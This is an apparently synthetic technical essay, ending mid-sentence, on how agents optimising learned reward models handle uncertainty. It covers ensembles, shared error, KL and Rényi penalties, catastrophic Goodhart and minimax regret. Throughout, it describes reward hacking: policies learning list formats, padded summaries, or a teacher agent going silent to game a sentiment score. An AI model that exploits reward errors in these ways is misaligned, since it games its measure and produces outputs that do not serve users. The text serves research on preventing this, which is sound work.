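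An agent can also have a sound reason to prefer R to L that involves neither ambiguity nor bad arithmetic. Halevy describes a suggestion, from joint work with Vincent Feltkamp, that people learned their caution in settings where one unknown affects many outcomes at once. Suppose two balls are drawn from the same urn, with replacement, and each pays 1 if it is the chosen colour. Urn 1 pays nothing a quarter of the time, while Urn 4 pays nothing half of the time because both draws are always the same colour.

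A deployed language model faces the same situation on a much larger scale. Over 100 conversations with different users, the divided opinions about R mostly average out, while L is worth 1 every time or 0 every time. An agent that takes the entropic value of its total reward, with θ at 1, values 100 uses of R at 38 and 100 uses of L at 0.69. Its strong preference for R could easily look like ambiguity aversion to an observer, even though it reduces every compound lottery correctly and trusts all its probabilities. A risk-neutral maxmin agent values both R and L at 50, and only U, whose odds nobody knows, at 0. For an agent that acts many times, the choice between L and U therefore isolates ambiguity, with U′ included to rule out a one-sided belief.

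## What happens when the true reward lies outside the assumed set

A maxmin agent's guarantee depends on how well its ambiguity set covers the true reward r*. Let V be a policy's worst-case expected reward over the set. If r* belongs to the set, the policy's expected true reward is at least V. If r* lies outside the set but stays within δ of some member on every response, the guarantee weakens to V − δ. This loss is minor when δ is small. But training favors responses that the reward model overrates, and on those responses the gap between r* and the set's members is likely to be large.

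In the example with an ensemble of five reward models, all five score response A at 1. Suppose that score is correct, and add response F, a long answer in list format that all five score at 2 although its true reward is 0. F's mean and lowest score are both 2, and a variance penalty subtracts nothing because the variance is zero. An agent that estimates noise from disagreement between the models treats the score as exact and doesn't shrink it. So the agent chooses F over A whether its pessimism comes from ambiguity aversion, risk aversion or a correction for estimation error.

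Adding k points to every model's score for a response adds k points to the response's value under the mean, the minimum, the variance penalty, CVaR and the entropic value. So if all the models make the same error in scoring a response, its final value is off by the full amount of that error, however pessimistic the rule is.

### The ensemble experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues, this time with ensembles of proxy reward models. The policy was a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped, because human raters disagree at about that rate or more.

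Best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies used values of n up to 12,500. Compared with the average single model, ensembles of five raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to over-optimisation, but using its lowest score or a variance penalty did not.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. A policy trained on a single noisy reward model needed β = 0.2, which reduced its performance considerably.

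Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during training. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. This suggests that the first policy was finding responses that some members overrated and others did not, an error that a cautious rule can catch. The experiment was less able to reveal errors that all the members shared, because the flipped labels were random and gave the five models no consistent bias, and because the gold model's preferences counted as the truth.

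Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and with it the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But on both tasks with preference data, two models with different pretraining seeds scored different responses highest out of the same 16 more than half the time.

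This let them compare five-member ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seed with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, as in the experiment of Coste and colleagues. When the largest reward models selected summaries of Reddit posts by mean score, the selected summaries beat the starting policy's 90% of the time with varied pretraining and 87.3% with varied fine-tuning, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining scores mattered less than how the members differed. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall.

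Some errors survived in every ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues describe five, across three tasks.

| Training goal | What the policy learned to do | What the data looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | Put about half of its answers in list format | About 8% lists among both preferred and rejected answers |
| Good Reddit summaries | Write summaries twice as long, and copy about twice as much from the post | Preferred summaries only slightly longer, with slightly more copying |
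| Factually consistent summaries | Write very short summaries, and leave out numbers | Labels for factual consistency, not preferences |

They suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Lists, for example, were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones, so a reward function that gives lists no credit might have fitted the comparisons about as well as the five members did. If so, the five were a poor sample of the reward functions consistent with the data, and a set built from the preference data could have included the missing one.

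In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found the same pattern with newer models. They trained TinyLlama policies against ensembles of four reward models, using the mean, minimum and variance rules. Their own method trains several specialised subnetworks inside one reward model and then merges them. With four or six active subnetworks, it generally produced higher gold scores than the ensembles. Its gold scores also fell after their peak, though much less than an ordinary reward model's. They trained the gold model on the same preference data as the proxies, so the test could not expose a bias in that data.

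### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection an ensemble loses when its members err together. In the simplest version of their model, member j's score for a response is the true reward plus an error c + u_j. The part c is common to all members, the part u_j belongs to one member, and all the parts are independent. Averaging J members leaves an error with variance

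Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

More members shrink the second term and never touch the first. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average is as reliable as the average of J_eff independent members, where

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Five reward models with correlation ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent models, and ten are equivalent to 1.82. Adding more models can't raise this above 2, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as the number of models grows.

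Disagreement between members depends only on the individual errors. Its expected size, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, is Var(u)(J − 1)/J. For five members with σ² = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean score | Expected disagreement | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.09 |

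The two middle columns always add up to one, so among ensembles with equally accurate members, the one with the least disagreement has the least reliable average. Cautious rules also weaken as shared error grows. If errors are normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 below their mean when ρ is 0, but only 0.37 below it when ρ is 0.9.

Could a developer estimate the shared part from the scores? Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without outside information or further assumptions, and the proof is short. Let h be any function of the response that averages zero over the candidates. Suppose the true reward is r* + h instead of r*, and every member's error is lower by h. Each score is then

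(r* + h) + (e_j − h) = r* + e_j,

the same as before. Either lists are worth two points more than other answers or every member overrates them by two, and nothing in the scores can show which.

Their next result says how much harm a search can do. Suppose the agent samples K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score, and that the error of the mean score has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive λ, the largest of the K errors averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. The best choice of λ turns this into

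√(2v log K).

On average, the winner's score exceeds its true reward by at most this bound, apart from an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, and its true reward falls short of the best in the sample by at most twice the bound. With σ² = 1, K = 32 and ρ = 0.5, the bound is 2.63 for one reward model, 2.04 for five, and 1.86 for an unlimited number. Searching 1,024 responses with the five models raises it to 2.88, which is higher than the bound for one model searching 32. When errors are independent and normal, the bound grows with K at the same rate as the largest error among the candidates, but the winner's own error may be much smaller.

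The bound also holds when the search adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors keep the same properties given everything the search has seen. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated policy training can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses where the scores are no longer calibrated.

They then measured the errors of real reward models against a held-out reward model from another family. Panels of four, drawn from three model families, had an effective size of about 1.5 independent models. With 32 candidates per prompt, going from one reward model to four cut the overstatement in the winning candidate's score from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The shortfall in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. Noise in the held-out model would look like shared error, so the true effective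 size could be higher.

A second test avoided that problem by using school mathematics, where the correct answer is known. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and 44 problems received at least one correct answer. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score across five reward models gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Worst-case scoring, which ranks answers by their lowest score, gave 13, as did penalising disagreement and weighting the models by their error correlations. The best single reward model gave 9. No rule was reliably better than the plain mean. Only 3% of all the answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference, but it does not support worst-case scoring over averaging. Coste and colleagues found a clear advantage for worst-case scoring under much heavier optimisation, with noisy labels that left more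 room for errors in individual reward models.

### Errors that outgrow the KL penalty

Different errors fall outside the KL penalty's ambiguity set. Within this set, the reward model can overrate a group of responses by at most β log(1/q), where q is the group's total probability under π0. This limit rises only logarithmically as the group becomes rarer.

Errors that grow faster can make learned rewards heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if learned rewards are heavy-tailed under π0, then for any target, however high, and any divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target while staying within that divergence of π0.

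The construction raises the total probability of responses that score above t from p_t under π0 to c/t. Each of these responses scores more than t, so this adds at least about c to the expected learned reward. The divergence is about (c/t) log(c/(t p_t)). With heavy tails, log(1/p_t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table compares a heavy tail, t^(−3), with a light exponential tail, e^(−t), for c = 10.

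| Threshold t | New probability of scores above t | Divergence, tail t^(−3) | Divergence, tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Gaining ten points of reward always requires a divergence of about ten with the light tail, but almost none with the heavy tail if the policy puts more probability on rare enough responses.

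If these extreme scores are mistakes, the reward model in the middle row of the heavy-tailed case overrates a one-in-a-billion group by about 1,000 points, while the set with β at 1 allows for an error of only 20.7. Raising β to 10 increases the allowance to 207, but at any β, the errors on sufficiently rare groups are larger than the set allows. Adding a constant to every true reward does not change any choice, and a suitable constant brings the error function Δr into the set whenever the average E_π0[exp(Δr/β)] is finite. The guarantee then weakens by β times the logarithm of that average, which is s²/(2β) for normal errors with mean zero and variance s². For heavy-tailed overestimates, the average is infinite at every β, so no penalty is strong enough to bring the true reward into the set.

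Kwa and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a vanishing divergence earns no more true reward than π0. Such a policy also loses little on average, unless rare responses can do extreme harm. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on the details of the run. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to find them when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target.

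Light-tailed error does not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the penalty raises the expected true reward without limit. This can fail if the error depends on the true reward. In their counterexample, true rewards are standard normal, and scores are exact except for responses with true rewards between −1 and 1, which receive normal noise with a variance of 4. The highest scores then come almost entirely from responses in that range that received large positive noise, so the average true reward of the top-scoring responses levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but responses with true rewards close to 1 need less noise to reach a high score, so they predominate.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues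 observed.

To test whether real errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal. On strings of random tokens, the smaller one's scores also looked normal, while the larger one's were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But that text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely but don't rule them out, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

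Later work has done more to analyse heavy tails than to find them in ordinary reward models. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed heavy-tailed rewards for some experiments and attacked the reward at the token level in others. They replaced the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. At order 2, this divergence is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C(π). In the t^(−3) example, C(π) is roughly 100t, so the penalty for the manoeuvre rises with t instead of falling. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence bounds the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy tails. In both kinds of experiment, the Rényi penalty kept learned and gold rewards closer together than the KL penalty did.

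The heaviness of a tail also depends on the scale of the scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so stretching the top of the scale doesn't change which response it picks, though it could turn a light tail into a heavy one and ruin a KL-penalised policy. The performance of best-of-n depends on the average true reward of the highest-ranked responses, which a developer can measure where a program checks the answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the tail of the scores for correct answers with the tail for incorrect ones. If the incorrect answers have the heavier tail, one of them will eventually get the highest score as n grows, even if correct answers score better on average. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail separately for each prompt and uses it to choose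 between optimism and pessimism. The estimate relies on a few extreme samples, and it describes the learned reward rather than its error.

### When the reference policy is itself a guess

The guarantee for the KL penalty also takes π0 as given. Developers often trust π0 because it imitates people, but it is a learned model of what people do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether a policy that stays close to π0 also stays close to what people do.

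A policy with a small KL divergence from an imitator can still diverge widely from the people it imitates, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator has too little data to exclude it and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always takes the action has a divergence of 6.9 from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the people. Training the imitator keeps the people's divergence from the imitator small, but this does not limit the policy's divergence from the people.

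This also reverses part of the case for reading the KL penalty as ambiguity aversion. The set allows larger errors where π0 is smaller. An imitator that is uncertain about what people would do in a new situation spreads its probability widely. This raises π0 for strange behaviour, so the agent guards against smaller errors there and is less cautious.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight.

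1. Take an event that has never happened before, and any model of the demonstrator.
2. Write a second model that behaves identically until the event and pursues maximum reward afterwards. This takes some extra code, of length Δ bits.
3. The data cannot favour the first model over the second, since their predictions have been the same so far. The second therefore keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight.
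4. A policy that switches to reward-seeking after the event pays a divergence of roughly Δ bits once, however many actions follow.

Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events still to come, and the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral, a language model released in 2023, as both the reference policy and the simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They capped the divergence at 10 or 20 for a whole conversation. With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored its silence as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came early, because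 once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral predicts more of them. With the smaller budget, the agent did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger.

A divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would keep silent in this way, so the policy probably diverged more from real people than from the model of them. The experiment supports the part of the argument about simple patterns that add little divergence. It does not test the claim that some simple strategy always achieves near-maximal reward, and both Mixtral and the training were weak by present standards.

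Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this by making the imitator pessimistic too. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. The method cannot be computed in practice. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is strong reason to think the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

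### A missing member, a miscalibrated distribution or a wrong prior

In ambiguity theory, the agent wrongly chooses response F because a reward function is missing from its set. Suppose somebody adds a sixth function, under which F is worth 0 and A is still worth 1. A maxmin agent switches to A because F's lowest score is now 0. The agent doesn't need to know how likely the sixth function is, which is useful when nobody can estimate that, but somebody has to think of the function first. If the preference data contain the bias, for example because raters reward confident wrong answers, a set of functions that fit the data closely will also exclude the true reward function.

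On the risk view, the agent's distribution is miscalibrated because it gives the sixth function no probability. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, and further comparisons on which all six functions agree would not raise it even if it started above zero. If the agent does include the sixth function, then with θ at 1, an agent that uses the entropic value switches from F to A when that function's probability passes 27%, while a risk-neutral agent switches only above 50%. A risk-averse agent that thinks a shared error improbable will still choose F.

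On the estimation view, the prior is wrong about noise. If the prior mean is 0 and true rewards have variance τ², the agent should account for a shared error with variance s² by shrinking F's score from 2 to 2τ²/(τ² + s²). This is below 1 when s² exceeds τ². The agent set s² to zero because its models agreed, but Afrin and Shihab's result means that no amount of agreement could justify this.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when independent noise has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward of responses scoring above t returns to the overall average as t grows. A risk-neutral agent with the correct prior would therefore ignore extreme scores, even without ambiguity aversion. If it instead assumed a normal prior and normal noise, it would shrink every score by the same proportion and still choose the highest-scoring response. A maxmin agent with a KL set has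 a similar problem, because the set leaves out errors in the far tail at every β.

### Evidence from outside the reward model

Several remedies change how the agent reacts to its scores without adding information about r*. They include a harsher penalty, a Rényi divergence in place of KL, more reward models with new fine-tuning seeds, and an upper limit on the reward. The limit removes heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues note that it can introduce its own error where true rewards are extreme, as for an agent that trades shares. These remedies can limit damage, and a wider set may happen to include r*. New pretraining seeds add a little information because each model sees a different sample of text, but the models still learn from the same comparisons.

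New human judgments of the policy's own responses bring in outside evidence. If raters compare lists with other answers, they can expose a preference for lists that the reward models learned by accident, though not a bias that the raters share. A program that checks an answer or runs a test avoids the raters' biases on the tasks where it applies. An agent can also get outside evidence by asking for help when it is uncertain, but if it asks only when the models in an ensemble disagree, it will miss the errors they share.

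Developers can also compare an ensemble with an outside judge, but the judge's own noise distorts the result. Afrin and Shihab show that this noise adds the same amount to the variance of each member's measured error and to the covariance between members, just as a shared error would. Using two judges with independent errors avoids this problem, because neither judge's noise affects the covariance between errors measured against one judge and errors measured against the other. In a simulation where the true error variance of the ensemble mean was 0.625, one noisy judge gave estimates as high as 1.63, while the two-judge estimate stayed at about 0.62.

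Suitable judges are harder to find in practice. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers have no answer key. Even with an answer key, Afrin and Shihab could not certify a useful limit on the search error for mathematics. Using 80 pairs of checked answers, they got a limit no tighter than the range of the scores, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

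## Worst-case reward against worst-case regret

A larger ambiguity set is more likely to contain the true reward, but it also contains more reward functions under which a maxmin agent's best options look bad. If the set is large enough, the agent may stop using what it knows.

### How a worst-case rule can ignore evidence

Suppose a developer can keep an old style of answer, worth 0, or switch to a new one whose true reward θ lies between −1 and 1. A test will estimate θ with noise of standard deviation 1. Before running it, the developer must decide which results would justify switching.

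Under the maxmin rule, the agent never switches. Keeping the old style earns 0 whatever θ is, while any plan that sometimes switches loses reward on average if θ is negative. For instance, switching after every positive result loses 0.17 on average when θ is −0.75. A more accurate test would not change the agent's choice, as long as the test could still be wrong.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a similar result for a class of policy decisions, in which maxmin rules keep the status quo whatever the data show. Leonard Savage made this complaint in 1951. Lecture slides from cemmap, a British centre for econometrics, quote him as saying that under the rule "no amount of relevant experimentation should deter the actor" from behaving as if completely ignorant. An agent can avoid this by using the data to narrow its set before applying the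 maxmin rule, as it does with sets built from preference data, but it remains overcautious about whatever the data can't settle.

Savage's alternative compares each policy with what was achievable. The regret of a policy π under a reward function r is

Regret(π, r) = max over β of E_β[r] − E_π[r],

where β ranges over the available policies. Both terms use the same r, so a policy has no regret under a reward function that makes every option equally bad. The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest.

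In the example, never switching has a regret of 1 if θ is 1, and always switching has a regret of 1 if θ is −1. Switching only after a positive result has a regret of at most 0.17, so an agent that minimises worst-case regret uses the test. A risk-neutral agent with no prior leaning would follow the same plan. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that neutral rules can nearly match pessimistic ones on worst-case regret.

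Using regret also removes one difficulty with reward ensembles. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection to the maxmin rule, that it concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. In an ensemble, that state may just be the model whose scores have the lowest zero. Adding a constant to one model's scores raises the value of the best policy and the value of the agent's policy equally, so regret stays the same. In the example with five models, the largest regret is 2 for response A and 3 for response B, both before and after the shift in zeros that gave B the higher minimum. The models still need a common unit, because doubling one model's scores doubles the regrets under that model.

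### The closed form and the water-filling policy

Wang and colleagues apply this rule to learned rewards. For a prompt with n possible responses, their main ambiguity set contains every list of mean rewards s that satisfies

Σ |s_i − r̂_i| ≤ δ.

The budget δ limits the total error across all the responses. A policy's worst-case reward over this set is

E_π[r̂] − δ max_i π_i,

because the adversary does most damage by lowering the response that the policy uses most. Its worst-case regret is

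max over i of { r̂_i − E_π[r̂] + δ(1 − π_i) }.

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Under any reward function, some policy that always gives a single response i is among the best.
2. Raising that response's reward by one point raises the best achievable value by one point and the agent's value by only π_i, which adds 1 − π_i to the regret. No other use of the budget adds more.
3. The adversary therefore puts its whole budget on the response for which the total is highest.

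With more than two responses, the worst case for regret is usually one where the reward model scores a good response too low and the policy rarely chooses it. Over-optimisation comes from the opposite error, where the reward model scores a response too high. The regret rule can still help by stopping the policy from concentrating on one high-scoring response.

Suppose an agent chooses between two responses with learned rewards of 1 and 0.5, the budget is 1, and the agent picks the first response with probability q. The worst-case reward is 0.5 + 0.5q − max(q, 1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5, so the maxmin agent splits its choices evenly. It would do the same if the two rewards were swapped. The worst-case regret is the larger of 1.5(1 − q) and 0.5q, which is smallest at q = 0.75.

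| True rewards | Always the first | 75/25 | 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), as learned | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| (2, 0.5) | 2 | 1.625 | 1.25 |
| (1, 1.5) | 1 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Largest regret | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The even split has the best guarantee, 0.25, but falls 0.75 short if the first response is even better than it looked.

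For any number of responses, Wang and colleagues show that the regret rule works like water-filling. It sets a level t and gives every response except the top one a probability of (r̂_i − t)/δ if its score is above t, and zero otherwise. The top response gets the rest. The level t is lowered until the scores above it exceed it by a total of δ. If, at that level, the gaps between the top score and the other scores above t add up to more than δ, t is raised until they no longer do. In the example, t is 0.25 and the second response gets a probability of 0.25. The maxmin rule instead divides probability evenly among the top few responses, so the ranking only determines which responses are in that group.

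The first response's share also changes more smoothly with the budget δ under the regret rule. It is 92% at δ = 0.6, 75% at δ = 1 and 55% at δ = 5. Under the maxmin rule, it drops from 100% to 50% as soon as δ passes 0.5.

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the maxmin policy whenever the reward model ranks every response correctly, even if the gaps between scores are wrong. But in that case, always giving the top-ranked response is better than either policy. If the ranking is backwards, so that the true rewards are 0.5 and 1, the even split earns 0.75 and the regret policy earns 0.625.

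The theorem also depends on the shape of the set. The next table uses the same learned rewards but allows different errors in the set.

| Errors allowed | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Total error at most 1 | 50/50 | 75/25 |
| Square root of the summed squares at most 1 | 69/31 | 68/32 |
| Each error at most 1 | 100/0 | 62.5/37.5 |

In the last row, the adversary lowers both rewards by 1 whatever the policy does. Their ranking doesn't change, so the maxmin agent always picks the higher-ranked response, while the regret agent hedges. The maxmin rule is therefore not always the more cautious one. It is too cautious in the first row because it is combined with a budget that the adversary can concentrate on a single response.

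### What the benchmark found

To train a language model this way, Wang and colleagues modify group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. They add a bonus to each learned reward, and within each group the bonus is larger for responses that score relatively well and that the policy gives relatively rarely.

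The policy was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the prompts came from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger "gold" reward model served as the true reward and labelled 20,000 comparisons to train the proxy. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of held-out pairs. Each run lasted 300 updates with 16 responses per prompt, and the results average five random seeds.

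| Method | Peak gain in gold score | Divergence from π0 at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, bonus shared across the group, growing budget | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Regret, bonus given to one response | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Caution substantially limited the worst-case-reward method, which gained 38% less than GRPO, a method that ignored uncertainty. The case for regret is weaker, because the simpler regret method did worse than GRPO and only the refined one did better. The refinements account for more of the refined method's advantage over GRPO than the change of criterion does.

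Several features of the test favoured the best regret method. Wang and colleagues describe using the gold model, which a developer would not have, to calibrate the method's budget and tune its settings, and they tried 20 combinations of budget growth and bonus sharing. No method used a KL penalty, the most popular safeguard. The ensembles consisted of five small reward models, whose weakness may explain why even their mean did badly.

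The results also depended on the quality of the proxy. The methods performed similarly with a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, but differed more with one that agreed on 73.6%. A single benchmark with one small policy can show that worst-case reward is sometimes far too cautious, but it can't establish that regret is the better criterion for large models or for errors from human raters.

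### The influence of an option that nobody chooses

Minimax regret has a well-known cost. Suppose two reward functions are possible and an agent must give a single response.

| | Reward under r₁ | Reward under r₂ | Largest regret, P and Q only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Q | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| S | −1 | 6.5 | – | 6 |

The agent prefers P when only P and Q are available. Adding S raises the best achievable reward under r₂ from 5 to 6.5, which increases P's largest regret, so the agent now prefers Q, though it never chooses S. If the agent can randomise, adding S still lowers the probability of P from 60% to 30%, and S has probability zero. Adding S doesn't change a maxmin agent's choice.

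The water-filling policy can show the same effect. In the example with learned rewards of 1 and 0.5, adding a third response with a learned reward of 0.4 raises the first response's probability from 75% to 90%, even though the third gets no probability. A length limit or content filter that removes some responses could therefore change how a model chooses among the rest.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in 1954. Its defenders can reply that the maxmin rule also gives up something. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) unified the axioms behind the regret rule, and *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) compares them with the axioms for other rules. Maxmin and minimax regret both give a complete and consistent ranking of the options on any one menu, respect dominance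 and weakly favour hedging, but they differ on two requirements.

- Menu independence means that adding an option never changes the ranking of the others. The maxmin rule satisfies it and minimax regret does not.
- Independence means that mixing every option with the same extra option leaves the ranking unchanged. Minimax regret satisfies it and the maxmin rule does not.

The maxmin rule violates independence in the earlier example of brief answers (C), thorough answers (D) and a compromise (E). Under this rule, E has a value of 0.4 and C has a value of 0. If a coin toss replaces each response with D half the time, E's value falls to 0.2 and C's rises to 0.5, which reverses their ranking. The toss halves every regret, so the ranking by regret stays the same. Maximising expected reward under a single distribution satisfies both requirements.

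Stoye's axioms limit the influence of unchosen options, since adding an option changes nothing unless it would be strictly the best under some reward function in the set. This gives a learned reward little protection, because an exploit is a response that some reward model scores extremely highly. Suppose four models in an ensemble give an exploit 0 and the fifth gives it 10, while response A scores 1 under all five. A's largest regret is 9 and the exploit's is 1, so an agent that minimizes worst-case regret chooses the exploit. An agent that maximizes worst-case reward chooses A, because its lowest score is 1 and the exploit's is 0. This is a serious argument for worst-case reward where individual models sometimes overrate bad responses, as in the noisy-label experiments of Coste and colleagues.

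### A form of ambiguity aversion or a rival to it

Regret aversion in this sense differs from risk aversion. If the agent has a single distribution over reward functions, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected reward, because the policy cannot affect the average of the best value achievable in hindsight. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, distinguishes Savage's rule, which is for agents with no probabilities, from the later "regret theory" in psychology and economics, which assumes known probabilities.

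The rule therefore departs from expected reward only when the agent faces ambiguity, and Stoye proposes identifying ambiguity by the resulting failures of menu independence. A second review, *New Perspectives on Statistical Decisions Under Ambiguity* (Stoye, 2012), treats minimax rules as a link between statistics and the literature on ambiguity aversion.

An agent that minimizes its largest regret prefers known odds on some menus but not others. Response R is a joke with a known even chance of earning 1, and response U is a correction worth either 1 to everyone or 0 to everyone. If these are the only options, R falls 0.5 short when U is worth 1, and U falls 0.5 short when it is worth 0. The agent is therefore indifferent, whereas most people in Ellsberg's pairwise choices strictly prefer the known odds. If the menu also includes U′, which is worth 1 exactly when U is worth 0, some response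 always earns 1. U and U′ then each have a largest regret of 1, while R's is still 0.5, so the agent prefers R. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) lists minimax regret among the rules that can resolve Ellsberg's paradox, but for these bets the rule produces a strict preference only when the opposite bet is also on the menu.

The maxmin rule also protects against a low reward, while minimax regret protects against falling far short of the best available option. In one of Gulko and Leung's examples, the maxmin rule picks an option that yields 4 in either state, and minimax regret picks one that yields 2 or 7, depending on the state. The regret agent accepts a lower guarantee because a certain 4 would fall 5 short of the best option in the good state. Minimax regret is more accurately described as a rival to the maxmin rule within the theory of ambiguity than as a milder version of it.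 It also does not fit the usual meaning of pessimism well, since the training method raises scores where a pessimistic method would lower them.

The argument for minimax regret has to rest on what users lose when the agent chooses a worse action, not on regret as an emotion. Bonanno assumes that people feel regret only if they learn that another action would have been better, and in one example the recommended action changes when the agent will see only its own payoff. Training on a reward model may never reveal the true reward r*, so by that standard an agent would seldom have anything to regret, even though users lose the same amount whether or not anyone finds out.

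### How large the set should be

The budget should cover the errors the reward model is likely to make on responses the policy will produce. Wang and colleagues estimate the budget by scoring a small sample of responses with both the proxy and the gold model and measuring the total difference. A developer without a gold model could use fresh human judgments, but would also have to convert the raters' comparisons to the reward model's scale.

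Total error is an awkward quantity when there are many possible responses. If the typical error is e points per response, the budget is ne. Once every response gets some probability, the water-filling policy gives response i

π_i = (1/n)(1 + (r̂_i − r̄)/e),

where r̄ is the mean score. With e at 2, a response one point above the mean is only 1.5 times as probable as under an even spread. An even spread over all possible texts would be mostly gibberish, whereas a KL-penalised agent falls back on the reference policy as its penalty grows. The training method avoids this because it compares only the 16 responses that the policy has just written, and it rescales the budget to match.

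The budget also grows with drift. For any λ above zero,

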